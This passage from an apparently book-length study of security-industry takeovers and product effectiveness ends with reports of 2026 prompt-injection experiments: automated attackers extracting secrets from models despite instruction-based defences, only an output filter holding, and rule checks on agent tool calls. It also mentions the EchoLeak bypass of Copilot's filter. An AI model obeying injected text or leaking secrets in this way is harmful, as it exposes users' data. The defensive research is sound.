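The CASB takeovers came closer together. In 2015 Microsoft bought Adallom for a reported $250 million or more, and Blue Coat, a maker of web proxies, bought Elastica for $280 million. Cisco bought CloudLock in 2016 for $293 million. McAfee completed its purchase of Skyhigh in January 2018 without disclosing the price.

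CASBs fitted easily into larger network products. A web gateway already inspected employees' traffic to the internet, and a broker in proxy mode inspected the part of that traffic that went to cloud services. A customer running both sent the same traffic through two similar machines. In 2019 Gartner coined the term "secure access service edge" (SASE) for a bundle of network connections and security functions that a customer rents from one cloud provider. The bundle included a CASB, a web gateway and a firewall.

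### What happened to the products afterwards

| Product | First buyer | Where it went next |
|---|---|---|
| Vontu (DLP) | Symantec, 2007 | Broadcom, 2019 |
| ArcSight (SIEM) | HP, 2010 | Micro Focus, 2017; OpenText, 2023 |
| QRadar (SIEM) | IBM, 2011 | Cloud version to Palo Alto Networks, 2024 |
| Adallom (CASB) | Microsoft, 2015 | Became Microsoft Defender for Cloud Apps |
| Elastica (CASB) | Blue Coat, 2015 | Symantec, 2016; Broadcom, 2019 |
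| Skyhigh (CASB) | McAfee, 2018 | Separate company again, 2022 |

Vendors that are acquired are often sold again. Symantec promised to keep Vontu as an independent unit with its own chief executive and sales staff. Twelve years later, it sold its whole enterprise security business, including DLP, to the chipmaker Broadcom for $10.7 billion. Daly, in *Broadcom broadens into security*, notes that the business's yearly sales of $2.4 billion had barely changed in three years, while customers' security budgets were growing. The figure covers many products, so it doesn't show how well DLP was selling.

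Palo Alto Networks wanted QRadar's customers to move to its own system, Cortex XSIAM, so a company that had spent years writing detection rules for QRadar had to plan a migration or find another supplier. Under Microsoft, by contrast, Adallom's product gained direct access to the Office services it was meant to protect and a place in Microsoft's larger subscriptions.

BlackBerry did badly out of buying Cylance, an antivirus company. It paid $1.4 billion in a deal announced in 2018, and six years later it agreed to sell Cylance to Arctic Wolf, another security company, for $160 million in cash and some shares. By then Cylance's rivals had also adopted machine learning, so the method that had set it apart was an ordinary part of antivirus software.

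A few specialists stayed independent by adding products until they became platforms. Check Point introduced its firewall in 1994. In 2003 it announced a deal to buy Zone Labs, which made a popular firewall for home computers, for about $205 million, and it has bought many other companies since. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that Check Point had revenue of $2.725 billion in 2025 and a market value of $18.9 billion. Its revenue was still growing that year, by 6 percent, though that is slow for the industry.

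Netskope began as a cloud access security broker (CASB) vendor in 2012, expanded into the wider secure access service edge (SASE) bundle, and went public in September 2025 at a valuation of about $7.3 billion. Takeovers of other CASB vendors had left room for an independent one. Microsoft's CASB worked best with Microsoft's services, but many customers also used Google, Salesforce and Box and wanted one set of rules for all of them.

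### Microsoft builds a firewall and an antivirus into Windows

Windows XP came with a firewall in 2001, but it was off by default, and few owners found it and turned it on. In August 2003 the Blaster worm infected computers by connecting to a Windows service that accepted requests from unknown computers. The Sasser worm spread in a similar way the next spring. In August 2004 Microsoft released Service Pack 2, a large free update to Windows XP that switched the firewall on by default. The firewall blocked incoming connections that the computer's own programs had not requested, and both worms needed such connections to spread.

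Worms of this kind became much less of a problem for home computers. When Zotob spread in August 2005, it mostly hit Windows 2000, which lacked the new firewall. The firewall was only partly responsible, because Service Pack 2 also made the attacked service harder to reach and memory errors harder to exploit. Conficker still infected millions of machines from late 2008, partly through office networks where administrators had opened the firewall for file sharing and partly through USB sticks. Meanwhile, many attackers had turned to email attachments and web pages, which got through the firewall because users fetched them themselves.

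Being turned on by default mattered more than the quality of the firewall. Products such as Zone Labs' ZoneAlarm could do more than Microsoft's firewall, including warning about programs that tried to send data out. But people had to install these products and respond to their prompts, and Microsoft's firewall protected millions who would never have done either. ZoneAlarm survived under Check Point's ownership, though few home users now have a reason to buy a firewall.

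Microsoft took years to build a good antivirus program. It bought GeCAD, a Romanian antivirus company, in 2003 and began selling OneCare, a subscription that included antivirus, in 2006. OneCare came last among 17 products in a test by AV-Comparatives in early 2007. Microsoft replaced it with a free download, Security Essentials, in 2009, and built antivirus into Windows 8 in 2012. Late that year, AV-Test refused to certify Security Essentials. Microsoft objected that very few of its customers had encountered the files its program missed.

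By mid-2019 Microsoft's antivirus had full marks from AV-Test. Many rivals also scored at or near the top, so the result doesn't show that Microsoft's product was better. But a free product that is on by default only has to be good enough that most people see no reason to pay for another. Being built into Windows also helped the product improve, because Microsoft could study suspicious files from hundreds of millions of computers. This is an extreme form of the advantage in threat research that Klepper's account of shakeouts predicts.

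Rivals complained that Microsoft was using its control of Windows unfairly. In 2006 Symantec and McAfee objected to a Windows Vista feature that stopped other programs from altering the core of the system. The feature kept out malicious programs but also blocked methods that some security products relied on. After pressure from the European Commission, Microsoft agreed to offer approved interfaces for those products to use instead.

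Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, complained to competition authorities in Russia in 2016 and in Europe the next year. It said that upgrades to Windows 10 turned on Microsoft's own antivirus and removed or disabled rival products that Microsoft considered incompatible. It also said that vendors had too little time to prepare for new versions. Microsoft kept its antivirus in Windows but promised to give rivals earlier access to updates and to change its notices to users, and Kaspersky dropped the European complaints in August 2017.

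Home antivirus vendors responded by merging and selling other products. Avast bought AVG in 2016, and NortonLifeLock, Symantec's former consumer business, bought Avast in 2022. The combined company, Gen Digital, sells identity protection and VPNs along with antivirus. Built-in protection is not always free, since Microsoft charges companies for a more advanced version of its own.

### The AI takeovers, 2024–2026

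The AI deals follow both older routes. Security platforms are buying specialist vendors, and so are the companies that make AI models. The table lists the main deals and their status on 5 December 2026.

| Buyer | Target | Price | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | About $500 million | Completed September 2024 |
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $650 million | Completed July 2025 |
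| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | About $250 million | Completed 2025 |
| Cato Networks | Aim Security | $300–350 million | Completed 2025 |
| CrowdStrike | Pangea | $260 million | Completed 2025 |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | $180 million | Completed 2025 |
| Check Point | Lakera | About $190 million | Completed late 2025 |
| OpenAI | Promptfoo | Undisclosed | Agreed March 2026; completion unconfirmed |
| Anthropic | Opaque Systems | Undisclosed | Agreed October 2026; completion unconfirmed |
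| CrowdStrike | Fiddler and Dreadnode | $495 million together | Announced November 2026; completion unconfirmed |
| CrowdStrike | Zscaler | $43.9 billion in shares | Not closed; due August 2027 to January 2028 |
| F5 | Zenity | About $700 million | Not closed; due January to March 2027 |

Several prices come from press reports or analysts and can be far off. Ynetnews' *Check Point acquires Lakera for $300 million to bolster AI security features* used an estimate. Check Point later reported paying about $190 million in cash, net of the cash Lakera held. That figure might exclude payments in shares or later bonuses, so the estimate may have been off by less than $110 million. Globes' *F5 to acquire Israeli cybersecurity co Zenity for $900m* (2026) gives a price for Zenity that is $200 million higher than F5's own figure.

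Forrester counted eight such takeovers in 18 months, worth a total of more than $2 billion. The eight are the first seven deals in the table and Tenable's purchase of Apex Security for about $105 million. Even without the 2026 deals, that total is well over twice what Daly and Coplan counted for DLP in three years.

The products are already becoming parts of platforms. Cisco says Robust Intelligence, which sold automated tests and a filter it called an AI firewall, is now the core of Cisco's AI Defense. Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced on 22 July 2025 that it had completed its purchase of Protect AI. It combined Protect AI's technology with its own in Prisma AIRS. SecurityInfoWatch's *Palo Alto Networks Completes Acquisition of Protect AI* describes Prisma AIRS as covering model scanning, posture management, automated attacks, runtime protection and agent security.

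CrowdStrike has gone furthest in buying up these tools. It got guardrails by buying Pangea. *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, 2026) explains that Fiddler tests agents before release, filters what they read and write, and helps developers find the step where an agent went wrong. Dreadnode attacks a customer's agents with more than 100 techniques and ranks the weaknesses it finds. CrowdStrike plans to feed those results into Falcon Guardian, which lists a company's agents and checks their settings. CrowdStrike also added a "kill switch" that lets an administrator stop an agent, cut its network access and keep it from restarting. It has an advantage over a start-up that designs the same switch because its software is already on the machines where many agents run.

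Zscaler is different because most of its business is controlling ordinary employees' access to applications, not AI security. CrowdStrike's executives say that their software monitors what an agent does on a device and that Zscaler's rules control where the agent can go, which is a plausible reason to combine them. But the $43.9 billion doesn't belong in a total for AI agent security. Neither does the $6.3 billion that Proofpoint, an email security company, has agreed to pay for the data security company Varonis, although Coker (2026), in *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*, calls Varonis an AI security specialist.

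F5's purchases suggest that buying one specialist may not be enough to cover AI security. It bought CalypsoAI, a guardrail company, for $180 million in 2025. In 2026 it bought SurePath AI to find employees' unapproved use of AI, according to Security World Market's *F5 acquires Surepath AI and launches AI Security Platform*. At the platform's launch, F5's chief product officer, Kunal Anand, said that most AI security was just "a wrapper around a chatbot". F5 then agreed to buy Zenity, for about four times what it paid for CalypsoAI, to get Zenity's knowledge of what agents are supposed to do. McAfee also made a second purchase after its first, Onigma, turned out not to cover enough of data loss prevention (DLP).

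Forrester expects these acquisitions to be easier to integrate than some earlier ones, because the companies are small and built their products for the cloud. It still tells customers to ask which features work now, which are only planned, and whether they will cost extra. If a customer chose a start-up for its excellent guardrail, the new owner's engineers may spend the year after the takeover connecting the guardrail to their console rather than improving it.

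### Model providers' own protections

OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo is the closest parallel to Microsoft's purchase of GeCAD. Promptfoo makes tools that attack an AI application and report which attacks succeed. OpenAI (2026) said it would build them into Frontier, its platform for creating and running agents, so that customers could test for prompt injection, data leaks and misuse of tools without buying another product. OpenAI also said that more than a quarter of the 500 largest American companies already used Promptfoo.

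Promptfoo's customers use it to compare models from different companies, and one of those companies, OpenAI, will now own it. Buying an antivirus program doesn't create this conflict of interest. OpenAI says it will continue Promptfoo's open-source version, so outsiders can inspect the published tests and make their own copy if they dislike the project's direction. They couldn't do this with any tests that OpenAI keeps for paying Frontier customers.

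Anthropic's purchase, Opaque Systems, uses hardware protections to let companies run AI on sensitive data, and its staff will help Anthropic strengthen the security controls on its models. Another developer, Cohere, has agreed to buy AISLE, which finds and repairs flaws in software. Both purchases strengthen the developers' platforms, but neither is mainly meant to replace a guardrail or an agent monitor.

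Model providers also build protection themselves. Microsoft had a prompt injection filter in Copilot before the EchoLeak attack got past it, and Anthropic's browser agent came with its own defences. A provider can train its model to resist hidden instructions, which no outside vendor can do to a closed model. It can also turn its filter on for every customer, as Microsoft did with the Windows firewall.

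But no AI provider has as large a share of its market as Windows had of personal computers in 2004. A company may run one agent on OpenAI's platform, another inside Microsoft 365 and a third on a freely downloadable model. Each provider's controls cover only its own platform. Such customers will want somebody to apply one set of rules to all their agents, and Netskope stayed in business by meeting the same kind of need.

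### How much faster the takeovers came

AI safety vendors were acquired sooner than vendors in earlier security booms, but how much sooner depends on the starting point. The table counts both from the first commercial product and from the year the danger became publicly clear.

| Market | Danger became plain | First takeover wave began | Years from danger | Years from first product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
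| Firewall | 1988, Morris worm | 1998 | 10 | 7 |
| Antivirus | 1983, Cohen's first demonstrations | 1994 | 11 | 7 |
| SIEM | Late 1990s, alert overload | 2006 | About 8 | About 7 |
| DLP | 2003, first breach-notification law | 2006 | 3 | 4–5 |
| CASB | 2010–2012, unapproved cloud use | 2015 | 3–5 | About 4 |
| AI agent security | 2022, prompt injection | 2024 | 2 | 1 |

The dates for SIEM, DLP and CASB are rough, and when a wave of acquisitions began is a matter of judgement. Cisco bought the maker of an early firewall in 1995, three years before the table's start date for the firewall wave. Robust Intelligence was the only large AI security deal of 2024. If the AI wave began with the cluster of deals in 2025, it started three years after prompt injection was named, the same interval as for DLP.

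The AI figures also leave out work that some of these companies did before ChatGPT. F5 says that CalypsoAI began in 2018, and Robust Intelligence followed a year later. Both worked on attacks against earlier kinds of machine learning, such as slightly altered images that a classifier mislabels, which researchers had demonstrated in 2013. The first takeover came eleven years after that demonstration, the same interval as for antivirus.

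Comparing the companies' ages when their deals were announced is steadier. AI security companies are selling somewhat younger than DLP companies did, but at about the same age as the cloud brokers. Of the DLP companies, Vontu was about six years old and Tablus five. Of the cloud brokers, Adallom and Elastica were about three, and Skyhigh about six. Of the AI security companies, CalypsoAI was seven, Robust Intelligence five, Lakera four, Protect AI three and Prompt Security two. Promptfoo was also two, based on the 2024 founding year given in TechInformed's *OpenAI moves to bring Promptfoo into Frontier*.

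Part of the reason is that no security company in 1991 had a platform to which it could add DEC's firewall. By 2024 several had thousands of customers, plenty of money and software that could connect to a newcomer's service. CRN's *Palo Alto Networks Completes $25B Acquisition Of CyberArk For Identity Security Push* reports that Palo Alto Networks now has a product in nearly every major security category, so a new category is a gap it can fill at once by buying a vendor.

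Early takeovers also commit acquirers before independent tests exist. A company spending $500 million can inspect a start-up's code and interview its customers, which ordinary customers can't do. Some acquirers already know the product, as Symantec did from its earlier partnership with Vontu. But even a careful acquirer can't look up how well a guardrail resists adaptive attacks if nobody has measured it. A high price is therefore weak evidence that a product works, and may show only that several platforms wanted one at the same time.

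### Which products may remain separate

Jonathan Care, an analyst at KuppingerCole who earlier defined the market for fraud detection at Gartner, thinks many of today's AI security categories will become features. He told Zorz (2026), in *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms*, that scanning models for hidden flaws, listing the components in an AI system, and most posture management would move into platforms for cloud security, data security or software development. He said that separate prompt-injection detectors were "on borrowed time" and would end up in gateways and model providers' guardrails.

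He expects one category to survive: products that decide, while an agent is working, what it may do and on whose behalf. He bases this on fraud detection. Early vendors sold separate tools, such as one that recognised a customer's device and another that applied rules. A real market formed when banks realised they needed to combine all these signals and approve or refuse each payment immediately.

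The comparison holds in one respect, because an agent's payment or file transfer also has to be approved or blocked before it happens. But banks can measure whether a new fraud filter helps, as Visa can in Grigg's example. Vendors of agent controls will rarely get such clear feedback, so they could find it harder than fraud vendors did to improve their products and prove their worth.

The takeovers that Care cites, such as Check Point's of Cyata and Cisco's of Astrix, mostly involve companies that deal with the identities of agents and other software. They show that platforms are buying AI security companies, but not that prompt-injection detection is disappearing as a separate product. The sales of Lakera and Protect AI are better evidence of that, since Lakera sold prompt filters and Protect AI scanned models. A product category can also survive even if the companies in it are bought. F5,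 for example, has already agreed to buy Zenity, which comes close to what Care describes.

Richard Stiennon of IT-Harvest rejects the idea that platforms are taking over. "There's no platform that can do it all and there never will be," he told Breen (2026), in *Platformisation is a myth*. He points to the industry's 4,000 vendors and says organisations still rely heavily on the best separate product for each job. His 2003 forecast about intrusion detection turned out to be too sweeping, and this one may too, but it is hard to see how a few platforms could have won while so many vendors remain.

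The number of vendors is a poor guide to where customers spend their money, though. Four thousand small companies could share a modest part of the market while ten platforms take the rest. New companies also keep replacing those that are acquired. Care, citing the research firm Pinpoint, says that 62 young security companies raised $1.16 billion in early funding rounds in the third quarter of 2026, even though the number of deals had fallen. Google's 2025 agreement to pay $32 billion for Wiz, a cloud security company then five years old, gives investors a reason to keep funding such companies.

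Care and Stiennon could both be right. Platforms absorbed DLP and most cloud brokers, yet the number of security vendors kept rising because each new technology created needs that the platforms did not yet meet. A specialist in prompt filtering may have only a year or two before its customers get something similar from a supplier they already use. A start-up that can contain a runaway agent or undo its changes would have fewer competitors for now, since hardly any product in Zeltser and Yu's catalogue does either.

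## Whether the products came to work

The takeover of a security company doesn't show that its product works, and "works" can mean three things. The product may stop the attacks the vendor sold it to stop. It may reduce the customer's losses, which stopping those attacks doesn't guarantee, because attackers can try another way in. And it may be worth its cost, including the staff who run it and the damage it does when it goes wrong.

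Blocked attacks are the easiest of these to measure, so the evidence on them is the strongest.

| Product | Stops its target attacks | Lowers losses | Worth its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antivirus | Good evidence for known malware | Suggestive | Probably, if free and built in |
| Firewall | Good evidence for unrequested connections | Suggestive | Probably, for a simple filter |
| SIEM | Weak for detection, better for investigation | Suggestive | Unknown |
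| DLP | Weak, mostly vendors' and users' accounts | Almost none | Unknown |
| CASB | Weak, mostly vendors' and users' accounts | Almost none | Unknown |

### Antivirus in ordinary use

Laboratory tests of antivirus software leave out the user. *A Clinical Study of Risk Factors Related to Malware Infections* (Lalonde Lévesque, Nsiempba and colleagues, 2013) followed 50 people in Montreal for four months, using a design borrowed from medical trials. The researchers sold them cheap laptops with Trend Micro's antivirus installed and refunded the price to those who came to monthly check-ups. The antivirus detected 95 separate threats on 19 of the machines. The researchers found that it had missed threats on ten machines.

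In a fuller analysis, Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues (2018, *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks*) counted 20 threats that the antivirus missed. Twelve were unwanted programs such as browser toolbars, seven were adware, and one was a fake antivirus program that asked for payment details. By that count, the antivirus caught 83 percent of threats, or 92 percent excluding the unwanted programs. Two laboratories had scored the same vendor's product at 98 and 99 percent for the same period.

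The gap is plausible but uncertain. One participant accounted for 28 of the 95 detections, so that person's habits could move the result by several points. The researchers could count only the missed threats that their own tools found, and Trend Micro partly funded the study. A larger limitation is the lack of a comparison group. All 50 participants had the antivirus, so nobody can tell how many of the 95 detected files would have done harm.

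The participants were poor judges of how well their antivirus protected them. Those whose antivirus had missed a threat rated the software 7.1 out of 10, and those without an infection rated it 7.8, a difference that chance could easily explain. In about half the reports on machines with missed threats, the owner had noticed nothing unusual.

Larger data sets do compare protected and unprotected computers. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues cite a 2009 report by the security company SurfRight, whose scanner found infections on 32 percent of protected machines and 46 percent of unprotected ones. If antivirus caused the whole difference, it prevented about three in ten infections. But SurfRight's users had often scanned their machines because they already suspected a problem. In 2013 Microsoft reported a much bigger difference. Computers without up-to-date antivirus were 5.5 times as likely to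 be infected as those with it, but Microsoft's tool searched only for widespread malware, which antivirus recognises best.

In both comparisons, some computers may also have been unprotected because they were infected, since some malware switches antivirus off. Still, the trial and the large data sets both indicate that antivirus stops a lot of common malware but misses some, which is a reasonable benefit from a program that now comes free with Windows.

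### Firewalls as protection and as a way in

A firewall is most clearly useful when it makes a service unreachable, as the Windows firewall did against worms that needed incoming connections. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024), a review of 18 studies, provides some evidence for companies too. It cites research on Fortune 500 networks in which the number of open ports, the points at which a machine accepts connections, predicted signs of compromise. A firewall can block access to an open port, but an administrator can also close it by turning off an unneeded service, so this result supports closing ports by any method.

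Owners often configured their firewalls badly. Avishai Wool, a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University, examined 37 corporate rule sets in a 2004 study and found that many broke well-established guidelines. More complex rule sets had more errors, and those on newer versions of the software had fewer. His larger 2010 study also found many badly configured firewalls and more errors in complex rule sets, but newer versions no longer had fewer errors. Wool had co-founded a company that sells tools for checking firewall rules, so he had an interest in finding mistakes, but he counted them against published criteria.

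Firewalls have also become a way into the networks they protect. Many run a virtual private network (VPN), which lets employees connect from outside, and a VPN has to accept a connection from anyone before it can check their password. Ranum and Avolio's mail proxy had very little code to get right, but a modern appliance may handle remote logins, inspect web traffic and run its own administration pages. A flaw in any of these can give an attacker control of the device, which usually can't run ordinary antivirus.

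Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that software flaws of all kinds were the starting point of 31 percent of breaches. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that they had overtaken stolen credentials for the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's annual report. VPNs, firewalls, routers and switches accounted for 5 percent of breaches, up from 1.5 percent a year earlier, according to Eclypsium, which sells protection for such devices.

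Part of that rise, possibly a large part, came from a change in how Verizon classifies remote-access cases. In the previous year's report, according to DomainTools, 20 percent of breaches involved exploited flaws, and 22 percent of the exploited flaws were in VPNs and other devices at the network's edge. If those edge-device flaws led to a proportionate share of breaches, attackers were already getting in through such devices in about 4 percent of all breaches.

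Insurance data point the same way. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* reports that customers of the insurer Coalition who had exposed devices from Fortinet, a firewall maker, were three times as likely to file a claim. Organisations running Pulse Secure's VPN software were 2.6 times as likely to suffer a ransomware incident, according to the ratings company BitSight. Neither figure proves that the products caused the higher risk, because organisations that leave them exposed may neglect other security measures too.

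Claims and breach reports don't justify removing firewalls, because they leave out the attacks that firewalls stopped. They do suggest that a firewall needs as much upkeep as the machines behind it and often doesn't get it. In Verizon's 2025 report, organisations had fully fixed only about 54 percent of the flaws in edge devices over the year, according to SecurityWeek.

### The thin evidence on SIEM, DLP and CASB

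A SIEM can be valuable even if it detects very little. In 2010 Verizon's investigators reported that 86 percent of the breached organisations they studied had evidence of the breach in their logs, yet outsiders had discovered most of the breaches. The logs were still useful afterwards, because a company that knows which files an intruder opened can fix the right vulnerability and notify the right customers, while a company without logs may have to assume that all its data was stolen.

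The evidence that detection products work is weaker. Canale's tuned SIEM rules, for example, missed most attacks of new types. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* found that several kinds of monitoring were associated with fewer insurance claims or less expensive breaches, but it did not find enough evidence to recommend any particular kind. Almost all of this evidence comes from questionnaires, because an outside scan can show that a port is open but not whether anyone reads the logs.

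The review does not discuss DLP or CASB products. This may partly reflect what researchers find easy to measure, a caution the review gives about controls with no results. DLP also seems to be fairly rare. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5 percent of companies in a commercial database of installed products had DLP, compared with 27 percent for firewall software, though the database probably misses some products.

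The successes of DLP and CASB are also hard to count. If DLP stops an employee from sending a spreadsheet to the wrong customer, there is no insurance claim or news report. A large company could learn more by letting DLP block such emails in a randomly chosen half of its departments and only record them in the rest, then counting confirmed leaks in each half independently of the product's alerts. A vendor confident in its product could offer to pay for the trial.

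### Why comparing companies misleads

The most convenient way to evaluate a product is to compare companies that have it with companies that don't. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) did this with the insurance broker's own records, matching clients' answers to a security questionnaire with a year of claims and incident notices. For each control, it divided the probability of a claim or notice among companies without the control by the probability among companies with it. A ratio of 2 means companies without the control were twice as likely to have a claim or notice.

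| Control | Ratio | Companies that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings on every machine | 5.58 | 96% |
| Limits on administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced endpoint security, a successor to antivirus | 2.23 | 82% |
| Security operations centre with SIEM alerts | 2.19 | 88% |
| Phishing exercises at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
| Network intrusion detection or prevention | 1.67 | 88% |

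The top result compares the 96 percent of companies that have enforced settings with the 4 percent that don't. In a sample of 1,000 companies, only 40 would lack them. If 2 percent of the others reported an incident, a ratio of 5.58 would depend on four or five incidents among those 40. Companies that lack something so common are probably unusual in other ways too.

A product can have a good ratio even if it does nothing. Suppose 5 percent of 1,000 careful companies suffer a breach each year, and 15 percent of 1,000 careless ones do. A useless product appeals mainly to careful companies, so 800 of them buy it, along with 200 careless ones. The 1,000 owners then have 70 breaches a year, and the 1,000 other companies have 130. That gives the product a ratio of 1.86, which is better than the ratio for phishing exercises.

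*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* cites a finding that 69 percent of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81 percent of those without it. An additional login check can't restore encrypted files, so the difference probably arose because companies careful enough to require one also tended to have better ways to recover.

Other biases make products look useless or even harmful. Attractive targets buy more protection, and so do companies that have just been attacked. Hajizada and colleagues measured the second effect by matching 102 American organisations that disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with 102 others of similar size in the same industries.

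| Average per organisation | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Security products, attacked | 2.43 | 6.51 |
| Security products, not attacked | 2.46 | 5.11 |
| Core categories covered (of four), attacked | 1.31 | 1.91 |
| Core categories covered (of four), not attacked | 1.41 | 1.37 |

The attacked organisations bought many of their security products after the attacks. A researcher who had only the 2022 figures would see that these organisations owned more products, and might wrongly conclude that the products had failed or attracted attackers. The difference in growth is statistically clear for the four core categories, which include firewalls and SIEM, but not for the total number of products.

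In the 2018 figures, the organisations that attackers later hit had about as many products as those they didn't hit. This is only weak evidence against the products, since the sample is small and the database doesn't record whether anyone had configured them properly. But it doesn't support the idea that owning more products is enough. Woods and Böhme also showed in *SoK*, their review of research on cyber risk, that simple statistical relationships in security data can produce spurious results.

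Gandal, Moore and colleagues tried to avoid both kinds of bias in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*. They used a compulsory Israeli government survey in which companies reported which of 20 precautions they took. In the raw data, companies with more precautions had more incidents. The researchers therefore looked for something that had led some companies to take precautions before the year in question, and chose a 2017 government security directive.

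Of the 993 companies that knew of the directive, 384 said they had fully implemented it. These companies took 15.8 precautions on average, compared with 14.7 for the rest, and 42 percent of them had to handle an incident, compared with 49 percent of the rest. If the additional 1.1 precautions caused the whole 7-point difference, each one lowered the chance of an incident by about 6 percentage points. The full calculation also allows for company size, industry and use of cloud services. By that calculation, adopting six basic precautions would cut the riskiest companies' probability of an incident from 80 to 42 percent.

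The estimate is valid only if the directive affected incidents solely through the precautions on the list. A company that works through more than 140 pages of government instructions may also train its staff better or respond faster to warnings. If so, the estimate includes the effects of good management as well as those of the precautions. The survey also counted attempted attacks as incidents if a security team had to deal with them, and only about a tenth of the companies with an incident reported any harm.

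Even if the estimate is right, it mainly supports precautions other than buying security products. Only one of the six precautions, malware detection, is among the five products compared here. The others are strong passwords, two-factor authentication, prompt updates, supported software and encryption. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, which drew on other studies, similarly found the most support for reducing the number of exposed services and fixing flaws quickly, and the least for particular security products. This finding is more convincing because most of the evidence came from insurers and security companies, some of which would have liked to find a product worth recommending.

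### When the product does the damage

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software, Falcon, that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Falcon runs partly in the core of Windows, where it can watch other programs and is hard for an attacker to remove. An error there stops the whole computer, whereas an error in an ordinary program usually stops only that program. The update made Falcon try to read a 21st value from a list of 20, and many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

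CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then many computers were crashing too quickly to receive a correction, so staff had to repair them one at a time. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. No attacker was involved. McAfee had caused a smaller outage in 2010, when an antivirus update mistook a Windows system file for a virus.

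The features that made the 2024 outage so severe also make Falcon useful. Deep access to the operating system lets it stop malware that would switch off a program with less access, and immediate updates protect every customer soon after CrowdStrike learns of a new attack. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing these updates in stages and giving customers more control over when they install them. This limits the damage from a bad update, but customers who wait remain unprotected against new attacks for longer.

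Buyers should count the risk of an outage as part of a product's price. In the example based on Grigg's formula, a product was worth $60,000 a year because it reduced the expected cost of attacks. If it also causes a $500,000 outage once in ten years, outages cost an average of $50,000 a year, and the licence fee could easily use up the remaining $10,000. Nobody knows whether Falcon's customers lost more from the outage than the product has saved them, because nobody has a good estimate of the savings.

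### What the useful products had in common

A narrow job makes a security product more reliable, but some broad products are still worth having. Simple packet filters do one narrow job. Wool found more errors in complicated rule sets, and attackers have broken in through appliances that had taken on many other jobs. DLP also did best with narrow tasks, such as blocking a file full of card numbers. Antivirus has a very broad job but is still useful because attackers reuse so much of their malware.

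Default settings matter because most people never change them, as the Windows firewall showed. The control with the highest ratio in Marsh McLennan's data was also software that enforces settings on every machine without the user having to act. But customers will switch off a default that is not right nearly all the time, as many did with FireEye's automatic deletion. CrowdStrike's automatic updates also spread one mistake to millions of machines at once.

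A control also works better if nothing attackers write can change its decision. A packet filter with a fixed rule against outside connections comes close, since it ignores the contents of the packet. A VPN login page is much more exposed, because it has to process whatever a stranger sends. Antivirus is exposed in another way, because attackers can buy a copy and alter their malware until it passes, as the researchers did with Cylance. It still stops the many attackers who don't bother, so resistance to attackers' input matters most against those who are persistent or well funded.

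Products that raise alerts need people to act on them. The SIEM figure from Marsh McLennan measures a staffed operations centre that uses a SIEM, so it can't separate the software's effect from the staff's. A simple firewall needs far less attention because it blocks connections on its own.

How thoroughly a company uses a control can matter as much as whether it has one. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* cites a study of Microsoft accounts in which multi-factor authentication cut the risk of compromise by 99 percent. In Marsh McLennan's data, companies that required it for remote logins, administrators and their most sensitive systems had a ratio of only 1.44. The requirement for administrators, taken alone, had a ratio of 0.85, meaning that companies with it reported slightly more incidents than companies without it. This is probably because attackers came in through other accounts,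 or because the companies that adopted the requirement faced more attacks to begin with.

### Controls outside the model

If a defence relies on an AI model, attackers can try to influence it through any text they get the model to read. Two experiments from 2026 tested defences that run as ordinary code outside the model.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an automated attacker could extract three secrets, such as a login token, from a model. The tests covered nine configurations, including one with no defence, and more than 20,000 attempts. Four defences relied on the model to protect itself, through security instructions or labels that separated the user's text from the developer's. The attacker eventually extracted nearly everything from all four, after 49 to 277 rounds of ten attempts. A filter on incoming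 text, which combined fixed rules with a second model, lasted only 39 rounds.

The defence that held was a short piece of code that compared each answer with the model's confidential instructions and blocked any match. Used alone or with the other defences, it had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attempts. That count may have missed some leaks, because the researchers looked only for the same kind of text match that the code blocked. A reworded or disguised secret could have passed both the filter and the scoring. Swept AI, the company behind the study, also sells tests of AI security.

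The output filter is essentially a small data loss prevention (DLP) product, and it too can miss paraphrases. It should protect a password, which a thief needs in full, better than a medical history, which the model could reveal in a summary. A developer can often avoid the problem by keeping passwords out of the model's instructions and having separate software log in, so that the model has no password to reveal.

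Combining the weaker defences did help. With every defence except the output filter in place, 23 of 5,000 attempts leaked something, but none revealed a whole secret.

An output filter can't stop an agent from deleting a file or making a payment. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) examined controls that check each tool call against a set of rules before it takes effect. They warned that researchers had mostly evaluated these controls with static tests, and proposed adaptive tests in which the attacker knows the rules. Testers should also record how much legitimate work the agent completes, how often it asks the user for approval and how much extra computing the control needs.

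They then ran a first test of this kind on Progent, a freely available control, with the small model Qwen2.5-7B. They repeated the whole test three times, and the table gives the averages for standard attacks.

| Tasks | Attacks that succeeded, without Progent | Attacks that succeeded, with Progent | Tasks completed, without Progent | Tasks completed, with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
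| Workplace chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Email, calendar and files | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
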